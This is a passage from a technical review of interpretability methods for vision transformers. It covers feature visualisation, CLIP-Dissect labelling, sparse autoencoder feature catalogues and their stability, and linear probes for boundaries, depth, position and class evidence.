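$$\sum_p \bigl(A_{l,p}(x)\bigr)_i$$

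with a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. At each of 400 steps they shifted, recoloured and added noise to eight copies of the image, so that the result would not depend on exact pixel values. Beside each synthetic image they placed the ImageNet photographs that excite the unit most, and a map of the patches on which it responds. One unit in layer 5 produces a texture like gravel. Its top photograph shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the map covers the pebbles and leaves out the lizard.

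The method worked on the 3,072 hidden units of each feed-forward network, but on queries, keys and values it produced high-frequency noise in both early and late layers. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network packs more than 768 features into the 768 entries of these vectors, so that each entry responds to several things. The architecture suggests a second reason. A nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which distinguishes single units from combinations of them. Single entries of a head's queries and keys have no such special status, because rotating both together leaves the attention weights unchanged.

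The images progressed with depth from edges and textures to parts and then to whole objects, much as they do in convolutional networks. The evidence is a large gallery of examples rather than a count. Some units in CLIP's layer 10 respond to a shared theme rather than a shared appearance. One responds to skulls, tombstones, zombies and bloody weapons, and another to disco balls, boomboxes and record players. Judged by appearance alone, such a unit mixes unrelated things, but they are connected in captions, which CLIP learned from.

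### Spatial information in the last layer

In most layers, the activation maps roughly outline a region of the image, but in the last layer they don't. A unit for shopping carts, for example, responds almost evenly across the whole image. To test this more systematically, Ghiasi's team took each unit's top images, blacked out the patches where the unit was inactive, and then blacked out a growing share of the active ones. In every layer but the last, the number of active patches fell in proportion to the share blacked out.

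They also applied ViT-B/16's [CLS] classifier, without retraining, to single patch tokens from the last layer. Its ImageNet accuracy averaged 75.75 percent and reached 80.16 percent at the best position, compared with 84.20 percent for [CLS]. They conclude that the last layer works like a learned average over all patches. If so, it overwrites local content with global content, one of the kinds of misintegration listed earlier.

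This contradicts the finding by Raghu's team that classifiers did poorly on single patch tokens from a model trained with [CLS]. A classifier trained on other tokens should hardly do better than one trained on the patch tokens themselves, so the difference probably comes from the models, which were trained differently. Krishna Kumar found that patch tokens in ViT-B become much more alike in the last few layers, which is closer to Ghiasi's result.

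In another experiment, Ghiasi's team kept [CLS] out of layers 1 to 11. At layer 12 they inserted a fixed [CLS] vector, computed without any image, and let it attend to the patches once. Accuracy was still 78.61 percent. The result supports the claim that by layer 11 the patch tokens hold nearly everything needed to name the class, and that one attention step can collect it. Ghiasi and colleagues go further and infer that [CLS] gathers global information mostly in the last layer, but in the intact network it may well start earlier, as Raghu's measurements suggest.

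### Labelling neurons with words

Inspecting images by hand for each unit is slow, so *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead. The method needs a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, and it has three steps.

1. CLIP's two encoders turn every image $x_i$ and every word $t_m$ into vectors $I_i$ and $T_m$. The dot products $P_{i,m}=I_i\cdot T_m$ measure how well each word fits each image.
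2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records the activation of neuron $k$ for each one, averaged over all positions in the image.
3. The neuron receives the word that best fits the images that excite it:

$$\text{label}(k)=\arg\max_m\;\Bigl(\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(t_m\mid B_k)\bigr]-\lambda\log p(t_m)\Bigr)$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of images that represent the neuron's concept. Since nobody knows which images belong to this set, the method assigns each of the top 100 images a probability of belonging to it, from 0.998 for the first down to 0.97 for the hundredth. The second term lowers the score of words that would fit almost any set of images.

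A classifier's output neurons can be used to test the labelling method, because their correct labels are known. Oikarinen and Weng's method labelled 95 percent of a ResNet-50's output neurons correctly when it chose from the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Labels chosen from the class names scored 0.97 for similarity in meaning to the correct labels, compared with 0.53 for labels chosen from the 20,000 most common English words and 0.42 for labels chosen from a list of 3,000 words. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, but the method's labels were a good match for 65.5 percent of 500 hidden neurons chosen at random.

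The method can also find the right label for a neuron when the images do not show what the label names. Using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs that includes no dogs, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons. A label therefore might not describe anything in the images used to produce it.

The method averages over positions and compares words with whole images, so it can't identify which part of a picture a neuron responds to. A neuron for the red paint of fire engines and another for their ladders could both receive the label "truck". Oikarinen and Weng say the method's main limitation is that it doesn't use spatial information.

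### From colour words to object words

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to every layer of four 12-layer ViTs: a supervised one, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. They labelled the 768 output neurons of each layer's feed-forward network, using 113,305 images and the list of 20,000 common words. They kept only the neurons that scored above their layer's mean, an average of 309 to 331 per layer depending on the model. The labels of these neurons comprised 1,450 different words. Two chatbots sorted the words into nine categories, and the researchers corrected the result by hand.

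| Category | Words | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | Largest category in layer 1 | Declining | Almost none in layer 12 |
| Textures and materials | 74 | Common | Common; almost half of labelled neurons in MAE | Fewer, but still present |
| Objects and machines | 449 | Small share | Growing; highest in CLIP | Dominant; steep rise in DINOv2's last layer |
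| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | Small share | Growing | Dominant, especially in DINOv2 and the supervised ViT |
| Places and buildings | 270 | Roughly level | Peak in DINOv2 | Roughly level |
| Activities | 154 | Roughly level | Peak in DINOv2 | About 25 percent in CLIP |
| Abstract words, names, unknown | 204 | Under 5 percent each | Under 5 percent each | Under 5 percent each |

Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels each, and late layers about twice as many. A ResNet-50 showed the same general order, with more emphasis on textures in its middle layers. A network trained on human judgements scored how complex each neuron's five top images look. Average complexity rose steadily with depth in every model except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped and rose again at the end.

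The complexity scores do not depend on the word list, so they independently support the overall order. The evidence for the rise in the number of concepts is weaker, because the method counts distinct words. In layer 1 of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons have the label "green", but they might all respond to the same thing, to 19 different shades, or to green at different positions. English has far more common words for objects than for colours, as the second column shows, so the method will find more variety among object neurons even if the features are equally varied.

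No category covers edges, curves or positions, because the 20,000 common words don't include phrases like "a line rising at 30 degrees". Neurons that detect such lines either fall below the threshold or get the nearest available word, perhaps "woven" or "tiles". The threshold also hides any difference in how readable the layers are, because cutting at the mean keeps about 40 percent of the neurons in every layer. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge this, and that many neurons respond to more than one concept.

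### Rewriting an activation with a sparse autoencoder

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, and describing neurons one by one will not recover the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the features directly. It learns a dictionary with more entries than the activation has numbers, and rewrites each activation as a sum of only a few entries. In the TopK version, an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers becomes a code $z$ with $f$ numbers, and the code gives back an approximation $\hat{x}$:

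$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\bigr),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest numbers and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary entry, a direction in the activation space. Training reduces the error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ plus a small term that reactivates unused entries.

Take an activation with three numbers, $x=(2.0,\,1.5,\,0.1)$, and a dictionary with four entries: "red" $(1,0,0)$, "round" $(0,1,0)$, "furry" $(0,0,1)$ and "striped" $(-0.6,0,0.8)$. Let $b_{\text{pre}}$ be zero and let the encoder simply take dot products with the entries. The four scores are 2.0, 1.5, 0.1 and −1.12. With $k=2$ only the first two survive, so

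$$\hat{x}=2.0\,(1,0,0)+1.5\,(0,1,0)=(2.0,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The SAE represents the token as a combination of "red" and "round", with a squared error of 0.01 out of 6.26, or 0.16 percent. It learns the directions for these features from many activations without labels, and people name them afterwards.

### Features rated and named by people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports the largest hand-made catalogue of this kind, with about 6,600 features. The researchers trained TopK SAEs layer by layer on the residual streams of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2 with registers, using all tokens from the ImageNet training images. They chose dictionary sizes and values of $k$ so that the SAEs left less than 15 percent of the activation unexplained. The catalogue omits anything the network stores in that remainder, possibly including weak signals about which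 colour goes with which shape.

Before naming anything, the researchers tested whether the features were easier to understand than the network's own neurons. For each layer, they drew 640 displays at random from a mix of features and neurons, without showing which was which. Raters said whether they could interpret each one ("Yes" counted as 1, "Maybe" as 0.5 and "No" as 0) and gave a short explanation. The raters were the researchers themselves and 16 students with no background in the field. Both groups found the SAE features clearly more interpretable than the neurons in every layer.

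The team then annotated 200 features per layer in each model and cross-checked the descriptions. The eleven categories include lines, shapes and positions, as well as "polysemantic" for features that respond to several distinct groups of patches and "uninterpretable" for those whose patches share no visible property. In all three models, colours and lines are prominent in early layers, and objects and their parts in later ones. This agrees with Dorszewski's result, although the units, labelling method and categories all differed.

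In layer 0 of the supervised ViT (layers are numbered from 0), one feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside a single patch. Because the network divides the image into patches, the feature misses corners that are split between two of them, which is a small failure to combine parts that belong together. In layer 5, a feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals.

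To study curves, the researchers drew synthetic images with a curve of known angle in every patch and recorded each feature's strongest response. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all of them. For positions they used mutual information, which measures how much the place of a patch tells one about whether a feature is active there:

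$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[r_p\log\frac{r_p}{r}+(1-r_p)\log\frac{1-r_p}{1-r}\right]$$

Here $r_p$ is how often the feature is active at place $p$, $r$ is the average over all $T$ places, and features scoring above 0.05 count as position detectors. These detectors respond to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers and to broader areas in deeper layers. Together they cover the whole image. The cutoff is a little strict for very precise detectors. For example, with natural logarithms and 196 patches, a feature that is always active on one patch and never elsewhere scores only 0.032, while a perfect detector for one row scores 0.26. The researchers report that other reasonable cutoffs give similar results.

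### Why the middle layers are harder to read

Features in the early and late layers were more interpretable than those in the middle layers. The researchers attribute this to the middle-layer features being more abstract, and give as examples the narrow space between two objects and the vanishing point where parallel lines meet.

The scores cannot distinguish an unclear feature from a clear one that is hard to put into words. The way features were displayed may have affected the scores. When displays show only the images that activate a feature most, early features look meaningless, because many of them respond to just one or two patches. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also showed the most strongly activating patches, and early features became consistently interpretable. Its displays included the ImageNet class associated with each feature and an estimate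 of which classes the feature's direction favours. The researchers found this class information especially helpful in late layers. A feature for the gap between two objects might need a different aid, such as a drawing of both objects with the patch marked between them.

The dictionaries could also be the cause. Deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more entries or a larger $k$ to reach the same reconstruction error. If a middle layer's dictionary is still too small, a single entry may represent several features, and raters will correctly find it confusing.

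A better test would show people a feature's top patches and, without asking them to name the feature, have them predict which of several new patches will also activate it. If they succeed in the middle layers as often as elsewhere, the features are consistent and people merely lack names for them. If they do worse there, researchers could repeat the test with larger dictionaries before attributing the problem to the network. The result matters especially for binding, because features that describe relations between objects seem to be among the hardest for raters to name.

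### Dictionaries that change from run to run

An SAE starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across random seeds. TopK SAEs, the kind used for the catalogue of 6,600 features, varied more across seeds than an older kind that penalises the size of the code. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as the complete list of features that the model "truly" uses.

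The share of features that are stable across seeds depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after training on a billion tokens, the share was about 64 percent at $k=64$, 56 percent at $k=128$ and almost zero at $k=256$. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable, with a score of 0.87 where guessing gives 0.5. Someone cataloguing features could therefore flag the doubtful ones without training several autoencoders.

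Some of this variation is structured. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable feature has little effect on its own. But the unstable features from different runs lie in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space. In the example above, one run might represent the plane of red and round with the features $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and another with $(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8,0)$. Both pairs span the same plane, but only the features in the first pair have simple names, "red" and "round".

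For vision models, *Archetypal SAE* (2025) raises the same problem and proposes tying the dictionary to the training data before training begins. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) disputes the resulting gain in stability. Two runs that start from the same decoder weights may end up close together without having converged on anything. Dictionary entries that stay near the average of the data will also look alike when compared by angle, whatever the runs have learned.

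Dictionary size also changes the features. A small dictionary may have one entry for dogs, while a larger one may split it into entries for terriers, poodles and hounds. A general "dog" entry can then stay off for some breeds. If the "poodle" entry already contains the direction for "dog", using both on a poodle wastes one of the $k$ places, so the "dog" entry is trained to stay off for poodles. This gap exists only in the dictionary, but someone reading the catalogue might conclude that the network fails to recognise poodles as dogs.

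### When one feature mixes two properties

If an annotator finds a feature that responds to red things and to round things, the network may have combined the two correctly, the network may have misintegrated them, or the SAE may have produced the combination. An example of a correct combination is a layer-9 feature in the supervised ViT that responds only to Granny Smith apples, which are green and round.

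The example above shows how an SAE can create such a feature. If a single entry $(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ replaces "red" and "round", its score for $x$ is 2.5. Since $2.5\times(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)=(2.0,\,1.5,\,0)$, this entry represents both properties and frees a place for "furry", which makes the reconstruction exact. The mixed dictionary is worse for a red square, with activation $(2,0,0)$, which it reconstructs as $(1.28,\,0.96,\,0)$. Training will therefore tend to merge two properties if they nearly always occur together in the training images, even when the network stores them separately.

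The first step is to test the feature on images where the properties occur separately as well as together, and to read the scores patch by patch. Suppose the token for a red ball is $(2,1.5,0)$, for a red square $(2,0,0)$, for a blue ball $(0,1.5,0)$ and for a blue square $(0,0,0)$. The mixed entry scores them 2.5, 1.6, 0.9 and 0. A picture of a red ball and a blue square then has an average score of 1.25, and so does a picture of a red square and a blue ball. Like a sum of attribute vectors, the averages don't show which colour belongs to which shape, and CLIP-Dissect works with averages of this kind. The highest single-patch score does distinguish the pictures, since it is 2.5 for the first and 1.6 for the second.

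The raw tokens show whether the network or the dictionary mixed the features. In this example, redness and roundness lie on separate axes, so a linear classifier trained on the raw activations can detect each one, and only the dictionary has merged them. If the network had merged them, the red square's token would be something like $(1.28,\,0.96,\,0)$, the same as a paler ball's, and no dictionary could recover the square's shape.

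Another check is to retrain the SAE with other seeds, sizes and values of $k$. If a mixed entry then splits cleanly into "red" and "round", it was probably an artefact of the SAE. A mixed entry that reappears across runs is weaker evidence of a fault in the network, because in every run the training objective rewards merging properties that occur together.

A clean, stable catalogue entry shows only that the activations contain a property. Ghiasi's team found a layer-6 unit in ViT-B/16 that responds to the grass and snow around a wolf, but not to the wolf. When they blacked out the main object in ImageNet images, the same model kept about 32 percent of its top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among its five best guesses), compared with 19 percent for a ResNet-50. The network evidently uses backgrounds, but neither result shows that it uses this unit. Showing that requires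 changing the feature inside the network and checking whether the output changes, as researchers have done with circuits built from SAE features. The same test applies to mixed features. If strengthening only "red" in a token makes later layers treat the object as rounder, the network itself has wrongly combined colour and shape.

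## Probes for edges, depth, position and class

In probing, a researcher chooses a property, such as how far away a surface is, and tests whether a small classifier can predict it from the activations of one layer. Cataloguing instead starts with the network's features and tries to describe each one.

### How a probing study works

Researchers first freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change, and pass labelled images through it. They store the tokens $x$ from one layer and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from each token. The simplest probe is linear:

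$$\hat{y}=w\cdot x+b$$

For ViT-B/16, a linear probe has 768 weights and a bias $b$. Researchers test the trained probe on held-out images and repeat the procedure at every layer. Plotting accuracy against layer shows where the property becomes easy to read.

Part of a high score may come from the probe's own learning ability. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, liken probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on more than the materials they receive. Their remedy, devised for language models, is a control task. Every word gets a random label that stays the same in the training and test data, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The selectivity of the probe is the difference between its two scores:

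$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Activations that clearly identify each word make any labelling of words easier to learn, even a random one. This weakens control tasks, which rely on the activations being no help with random labels. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests in the same paper ranked it as highly selective.

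For a numerical property such as distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the target values as a control and reports how much smaller the real error is than the control error, as $1-\text{error}_{\text{real}}/\text{error}_{\text{control}}$. This control would be too lenient for photographs of rooms. The floor at the bottom of the picture is usually close to the camera, so a probe could beat the control just by using a patch's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models by shuffling labels only among items at the same position. For images, the equivalent would be to shuffle distances only among patches at the same place in different photographs.

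### Decodable and used

A more powerful probe can compute a property that the network has not computed. Suppose a token holds the brightness of the left and right halves of its patch, $l$ and $r$, each 0 or 1. The patch contains an edge if they differ, as in $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. No linear probe can separate these two cases from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. A probe with two hidden units can, by computing $\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)$, which is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise. Its perfect score would show only that the token holds the brightness values needed to detect an edge, because the probe itself compares them.

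Linear probes reduce this risk. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than probes with a hidden layer, at similar accuracy. A linear probe also reads the residual stream in a similar way to a ViT's own layers, so if it succeeds, the next layer could probably read the property too.

A probe may decode a property that the next layer does not use. The property may be decodable because it accompanies something else the network needs, and have no effect of its own on the output. As with a catalogued feature, only a change made inside the network can show whether the output depends on the property.

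### Boundaries and depth

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images. Some probes predicted whether a patch contains part of a boundary that most human annotators had drawn, using 200 training images from the BSDS500 dataset. Others predicted the average distance of the surface in each patch, using 675 training photographs of rooms from NYU Depth V2. As a control, Sanghavi repeated both experiments on the same architecture with random weights. This control shows what training the model contributed, whereas a control with random labels tests the probe.

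The table gives linear probe results. The boundary score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Guessing would score about 0.34 because 34 percent of the test patches contain a boundary. A dash means the paper's tables give no figure for that layer.

| Layer | Boundary, trained | Boundary, untrained | Distance error, trained | Distance error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m |
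| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 m | – |
| 4 | – | – | 0.887 m | 1.112 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m |

Sanghavi's main finding is that probes detect boundaries best at layer 5 and estimate depth best at layer 8. He explains this gap by arguing that depth cues, such as converging walls and the relative sizes of objects, must be gathered from the whole image. The peaks are weak evidence for the gap, because the reported depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8. Probes with a hidden layer show no clear gap either, since their boundary score peaks at layers 6 and 7 and their depth score at layer 6.

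The layers at which the two measures improve are better evidence. By layer 3, the boundary score has reached 96 percent of its total improvement, but the distance error only 20 percent. By layer 4, the distance error has reached 95 percent. So boundaries become readable before depth, but probably by about one layer rather than the two or three Sanghavi reports.

The untrained network's boundary score rises from 0.39 at the input to 0.60 by layer 3, perhaps because random hidden units already turn differences in brightness into something a linear probe can read, as in the example above. At layer 12, a linear probe on single patches scores only 0.02 higher on the trained classifier than on the untrained network. For depth, the best trained layer's error is about 18 percent lower than the best untrained layer's (the paper's text gives 23 percent).

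Sanghavi added two interventions. In one, he removed from every token its component along the depth probe's weight vector $w$, and the probe's error rose by 49 to 165 percent. Removing a random direction usually changed it by less than 2 percent. However, the damage follows from the arithmetic. With $\hat{w}=w/\lVert w\rVert$,

$$w\cdot\bigl(x-(x\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}\bigr)+b=w\cdot x-w\cdot x+b=b$$

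With the direction removed, the probe gives the same distance for every patch, whatever the network represents. Sanghavi acknowledges that the direction is therefore important for the probe, but not necessarily for the network. The result also doesn't show that depth lies along a single direction. Showing that would require training a new probe after the removal and finding that it fails.

For the other intervention, he took 20 pairs of images with very different depths. At one layer, he replaced the depth component of one image's tokens with the other's and let the network continue. After a change at layer 8, 76 percent of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18 percent at layer 12. After a change at layer 1, 12 percent remained at layer 2. He concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. The decline could also occur because each layer has its own probe. If the probes at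 layers 8 and 9 read directions 60 degrees apart, the layer 9 probe would detect only about half of a change that the residual stream had carried along intact. Neither intervention measured the network's classifications, so we don't know whether it uses depth to classify objects.

### Position

The layer at which a probe can first read a patch's position depends on how position enters the network. The ViTs described so far mostly add a position embedding to each token at the input. Several newer models, including DINOv3, instead use rotary embeddings, which add nothing to the tokens. Every attention head rotates its queries and keys by angles that depend on the patch's row and column.

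In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compared four models with added position embeddings and four rotary models. They measured how closely the similarity between two tokens follows the distance between their patches. Because neighbouring patches often look alike, they shuffled the patches' contents and kept the positional signal in place. In the models with added embeddings, this match between similarity and distance was present from the start, and in the supervised ViT-B it had reached 93 percent of its peak after two layers. In the rotary models it began at zero and reached 68 to 100 percent of its peak after four layers.

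They then tested whether the network uses position. They found that 20 of the 3,840 features in a sparse autoencoder trained on the supervised ViT-B respond to particular rows or columns. Setting these to zero reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying a patch's exact position from 99.7 to 22.9 percent, while removing 20 random features left it at 99.1. Swapping the positional features between patches, with the image unchanged, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 points across the models with added position embeddings. This agrees with Krishna Kumar's finding that trained ViTs depend on their position embeddings.

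Too much positional information can cause misintegration. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) probed ViTs on 100 microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. A linear probe on DINOv2's output could predict a patch's horizontal position with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.8. Some entries of the output vector were almost pure gradients across the image, whatever it showed. These gradients can cause a simple segmentation method to wrongly split one uniform material into several regions. Positional information declined with depth in DINOv2 but increased in DINOv3, which applies its positional rotations again at every layer. Supervised models and CLIP had much less of it at the output.

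### Class evidence in single patches

A classifier's last step multiplies the final [CLS] vector by a matrix $E$ with one row per class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied this matrix to every token at every layer, which is possible because all of them have the same length as the final vector. No new training is necessary. For token $i$ after layer $b$, the class scores are $p_i^b=E\,x_i^b$, and the token's identifiability is

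$$r=1-\frac{\text{number of classes that score above the correct one}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

A token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first. With 1,000 classes, it still scores 0.9 when a hundred wrong classes rank above the correct one.

Average identifiability rose with depth in all seven supervised ViTs that Vilas's team tested, and varied more among patch tokens than among [CLS] tokens. In the last layer, 67 percent of patch tokens in ViT-B/16 and 61 percent in ViT-B/32 ranked the correct class first, which fits Ghiasi's finding that the [CLS] classifier also works on single patches. When the team blocked attention between different patches in ViT-B/32, the share fell from 61 to 0.12 percent, about chance. Blocking attention from the patches to [CLS] made no difference. Patches therefore build up class evidence by exchanging information. Attention layers promoted the correct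 class in many tokens from early on, while feed-forward layers made stronger changes, mostly near the end of the network.

The projection measures alignment with the directions the final classifier uses, so it can miss class information that an early layer stores in some other direction. An ordinary linear probe would find that information, but may also find information the classifier doesn't use. Vilas and colleagues trained linear probes on ViT-B/32 and found that they often decoded the class better than the projection did in the inner layers. But when the researchers removed patches in ranked order, a ranking built on the projection significantly predicted which patches mattered to the network's decision, while a ranking by the probes' scores did not. The comparison somewhat favours the projection, because its ranking also included how [CLS] attends to each patch.

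### Context or misintegration?

The images in this study came with outlines of the labelled object, so patches on the object could be compared with background patches. Class evidence appeared earlier and more strongly on the object. By the last layer of ViT-B/32, however, the object's class also ranked first for 56 percent of background tokens, compared with 72 percent of object tokens.

Vilas's team then removed either the background patches or the object patches from the input. The figure for object tokens fell from 72 to 45 percent without the background, and the figure for background tokens fell from 56 to 39 percent without the object. Some of the class evidence in the background tokens had therefore come from the object, but much of it arose with no object present. The remaining tokens kept their positions and so roughly outlined the gap, which may have helped a little.

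A background token that represents grass and also raises the score for "zebra" provides useful context to a network that has to name the main object. Savannah is good evidence for a zebra, and training rewards any evidence that predicts the label. It is misintegration if the token stops representing grass, or if it still raises the zebra score when the animal on the grass is a cow and this changes the network's answer.

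The projection can't distinguish these cases because it measures only support for the classes in the label set. Probing the same background tokens for their own material would show whether they still encode "grass", and placing objects on unusual backgrounds would show whether the context overrides the object. Without both tests, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that the middle layers wrongly combine object and background, since their tokens still differ clearly there. The evidence is stronger for the last layer, where over half of the background tokens favour the object's class. In Sanghavi's similar model, a linear probe could recover hardly any boundary information at that point.

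### The best layer for a task

Most systems that use a pretrained ViT take their features from its last or second-to-last layer. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer ViT by matching images to captions, as CLIP does, and later added video. They then froze it and tested its layers on many tasks. The table compares it with four other encoders, one of which, AIMv2, learned by generating captions. Each cell gives the best layer's score, with the layer number in brackets, followed by the last layer's score. Higher scores are better for tracking objects through a video and dividing a scene into labelled regions, and lower scores are better for depth error.

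| Encoder | Layers | Tracking | Segmentation | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | 24 | 39.4 (17), 37.1 | 39.4 (19), 38.3 | 0.366 (19), 0.397 |
| AIMv2-3B | 24 | 54.7 (13), 29.3 | 41.6 (20), 31.9 | 0.311 (16), 0.326 |
| SigLIP2-so | 27 | 51.4 (15), 45.3 | 44.0 (24), 42.9 | 0.306 (25), 0.329 |
| DINOv2-g | 40 | 58.5 (40), 58.5 | 48.7 (37), 48.4 | 0.279 (27), 0.290 |
| Perception Encoder | 50 | 56.8 (32), 42.8 | 41.5 (44), 38.6 | 0.249 (39), 0.309 |

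The drop in performance over the last layers is large in some encoders and negligible in DINOv2. Bolya and colleagues noticed that it is smaller for tasks closer to the pretraining objective. They interpret the last layers as a decoder that turns general features into what the training loss requires, much as He and colleagues did for masked autoencoders.

The best layer also depends on how the features are read. The tracker compares patch tokens directly, without any training, and works best at layer 32. From layer 33 on, a few background tokens carry global information and all the others attend to them, which interferes with direct comparison. Depth estimation worked best at layer 39, with a trained decoder that can use these tokens. This may be one reason depth peaks later here than in Sanghavi's study, where each probe read a single token.

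In a vision-language model, an image encoder supplies tokens to a language model. With the Perception Encoder, taking these tokens from layer 47 instead of layer 50 raised the average score for questions about charts and documents from 56.6 to 65.9. It slightly lowered the captioning score, which is on a different scale, from 116.7 to 115.7. The last three layers evidently help to describe the scene as a whole but make small text in it harder to read.

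Bolya's team moved much of this information to the output by further training. When they trained the last layer to reproduce the network's own layer 41, it did well on detection, depth and segmentation but still poorly on tracking. When they trained it on both this target and a second one, based on object masks from a separate segmentation model, it scored 61.5 on tracking, compared with 42.8 in the original network. Some of that gain came from the segmentation model's information about object outlines.

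*Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) compared encoder layers in two finished vision-language models, one with a 27-layer SigLIP encoder and one with a 24-layer CLIP encoder. Both models normally use the second-to-last layer. Across seven image and video benchmarks, another layer did better in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. For CLIP, the best layer was always between 20 and 23. For SigLIP, it was the last layer on five of the seven benchmarks, so avoiding the last layer is no more reliable as a general rule than using the second-to-last.

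These margins are small, and the best of many layers will often beat a fixed one by chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions, for example, the sampling error is about two points. But both language models had learned to work with the default layer, which put every other layer at a disadvantage.

Testing every layer is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried to predict the best one from 100 unlabelled examples. They averaged each example's patch tokens, computed the similarities between all the examples, and calculated the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the resulting matrix, scaled to add up to one:

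$$H=-\sum_j\lambda_j\log\lambda_j$$

High entropy means that the examples spread out in many directions. For SigLIP, the three layers with the highest entropy included the best layer on all seven benchmarks, while the last three layers included it on six. For CLIP, the three layers with the highest entropy included the best layer on only two benchmarks. On a test of where people are looking, the layer with the highest entropy scored 26.5 percent, while the best layer scored 37.0 percent.

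A property that is hard to decode from a network's last layer may have been easier to decode earlier, for example two thirds of the way through. If a vision-language model confuses two objects, probing the encoder's earlier layers can show whether any of them distinguish the objects. This helps in deciding whether to use features from a different layer or train a different encoder.

### The order in which properties become readable

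In a supervised ViT-B with added position embeddings, a linear probe can read position from the start, boundaries by about layer 3 and depth by about layer 4. Class evidence grows through all the layers, first on the object and later in the background. Boundaries and depth are harder to read by the end. This order combines separate studies of slightly different models. In models with rotary position embeddings, position would become readable later.

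The feature catalogues agree that features broadly progress from lines and simple shapes to objects. Their position detectors become less precise with depth, which is consistent with the decline of position information in DINOv2 but not with its rise in DINOv3. Ghiasi's activation maps stay local until the last layer. In Sanghavi's probes, boundary information is still strong at layer 8 and mostly gone by layer 12.

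Probes and feature catalogues agree less well on the exact layers. Line and curve detectors appear in the first two layers, while boundary probes keep improving until layer 5. The people who labelled the boundaries outlined objects but left out stripes and shadows, so predicting those boundaries takes more than detecting lines. The catalogues have no category for scene depth, although a linear probe can read it from the middle layers, where annotators found features hardest to name. Some of those features may represent the layout of the scene, and a simple test would be to compare their directions with that of a depth probe.

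## Probes for which patches belong to the same object

IsSameObject is a relation between two patches, so the probes that Li and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025 take two tokens and predict whether they belong to the same object. A probe for edges, distance or position needs only one token. A wrong prediction can mean that the network has grouped the patches wrongly, or only that the probe has missed what the network represents. Correct grouping is only part of binding. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also ask which features, such as "blue" and "circle", belong to the same object.

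### Why the probe has to multiply

Li's group froze DINOv2-Large, which has 24 layers, and trained probes at each layer on ADE20K, a set of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Each image had 1,369 patches. In every pass through the data, they drew 64 patches per image at random and trained the probes on pairs of them.

A linear probe for two tokens $x$ and $y$ adds a score for one to a score for the other:

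$$\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b)$$

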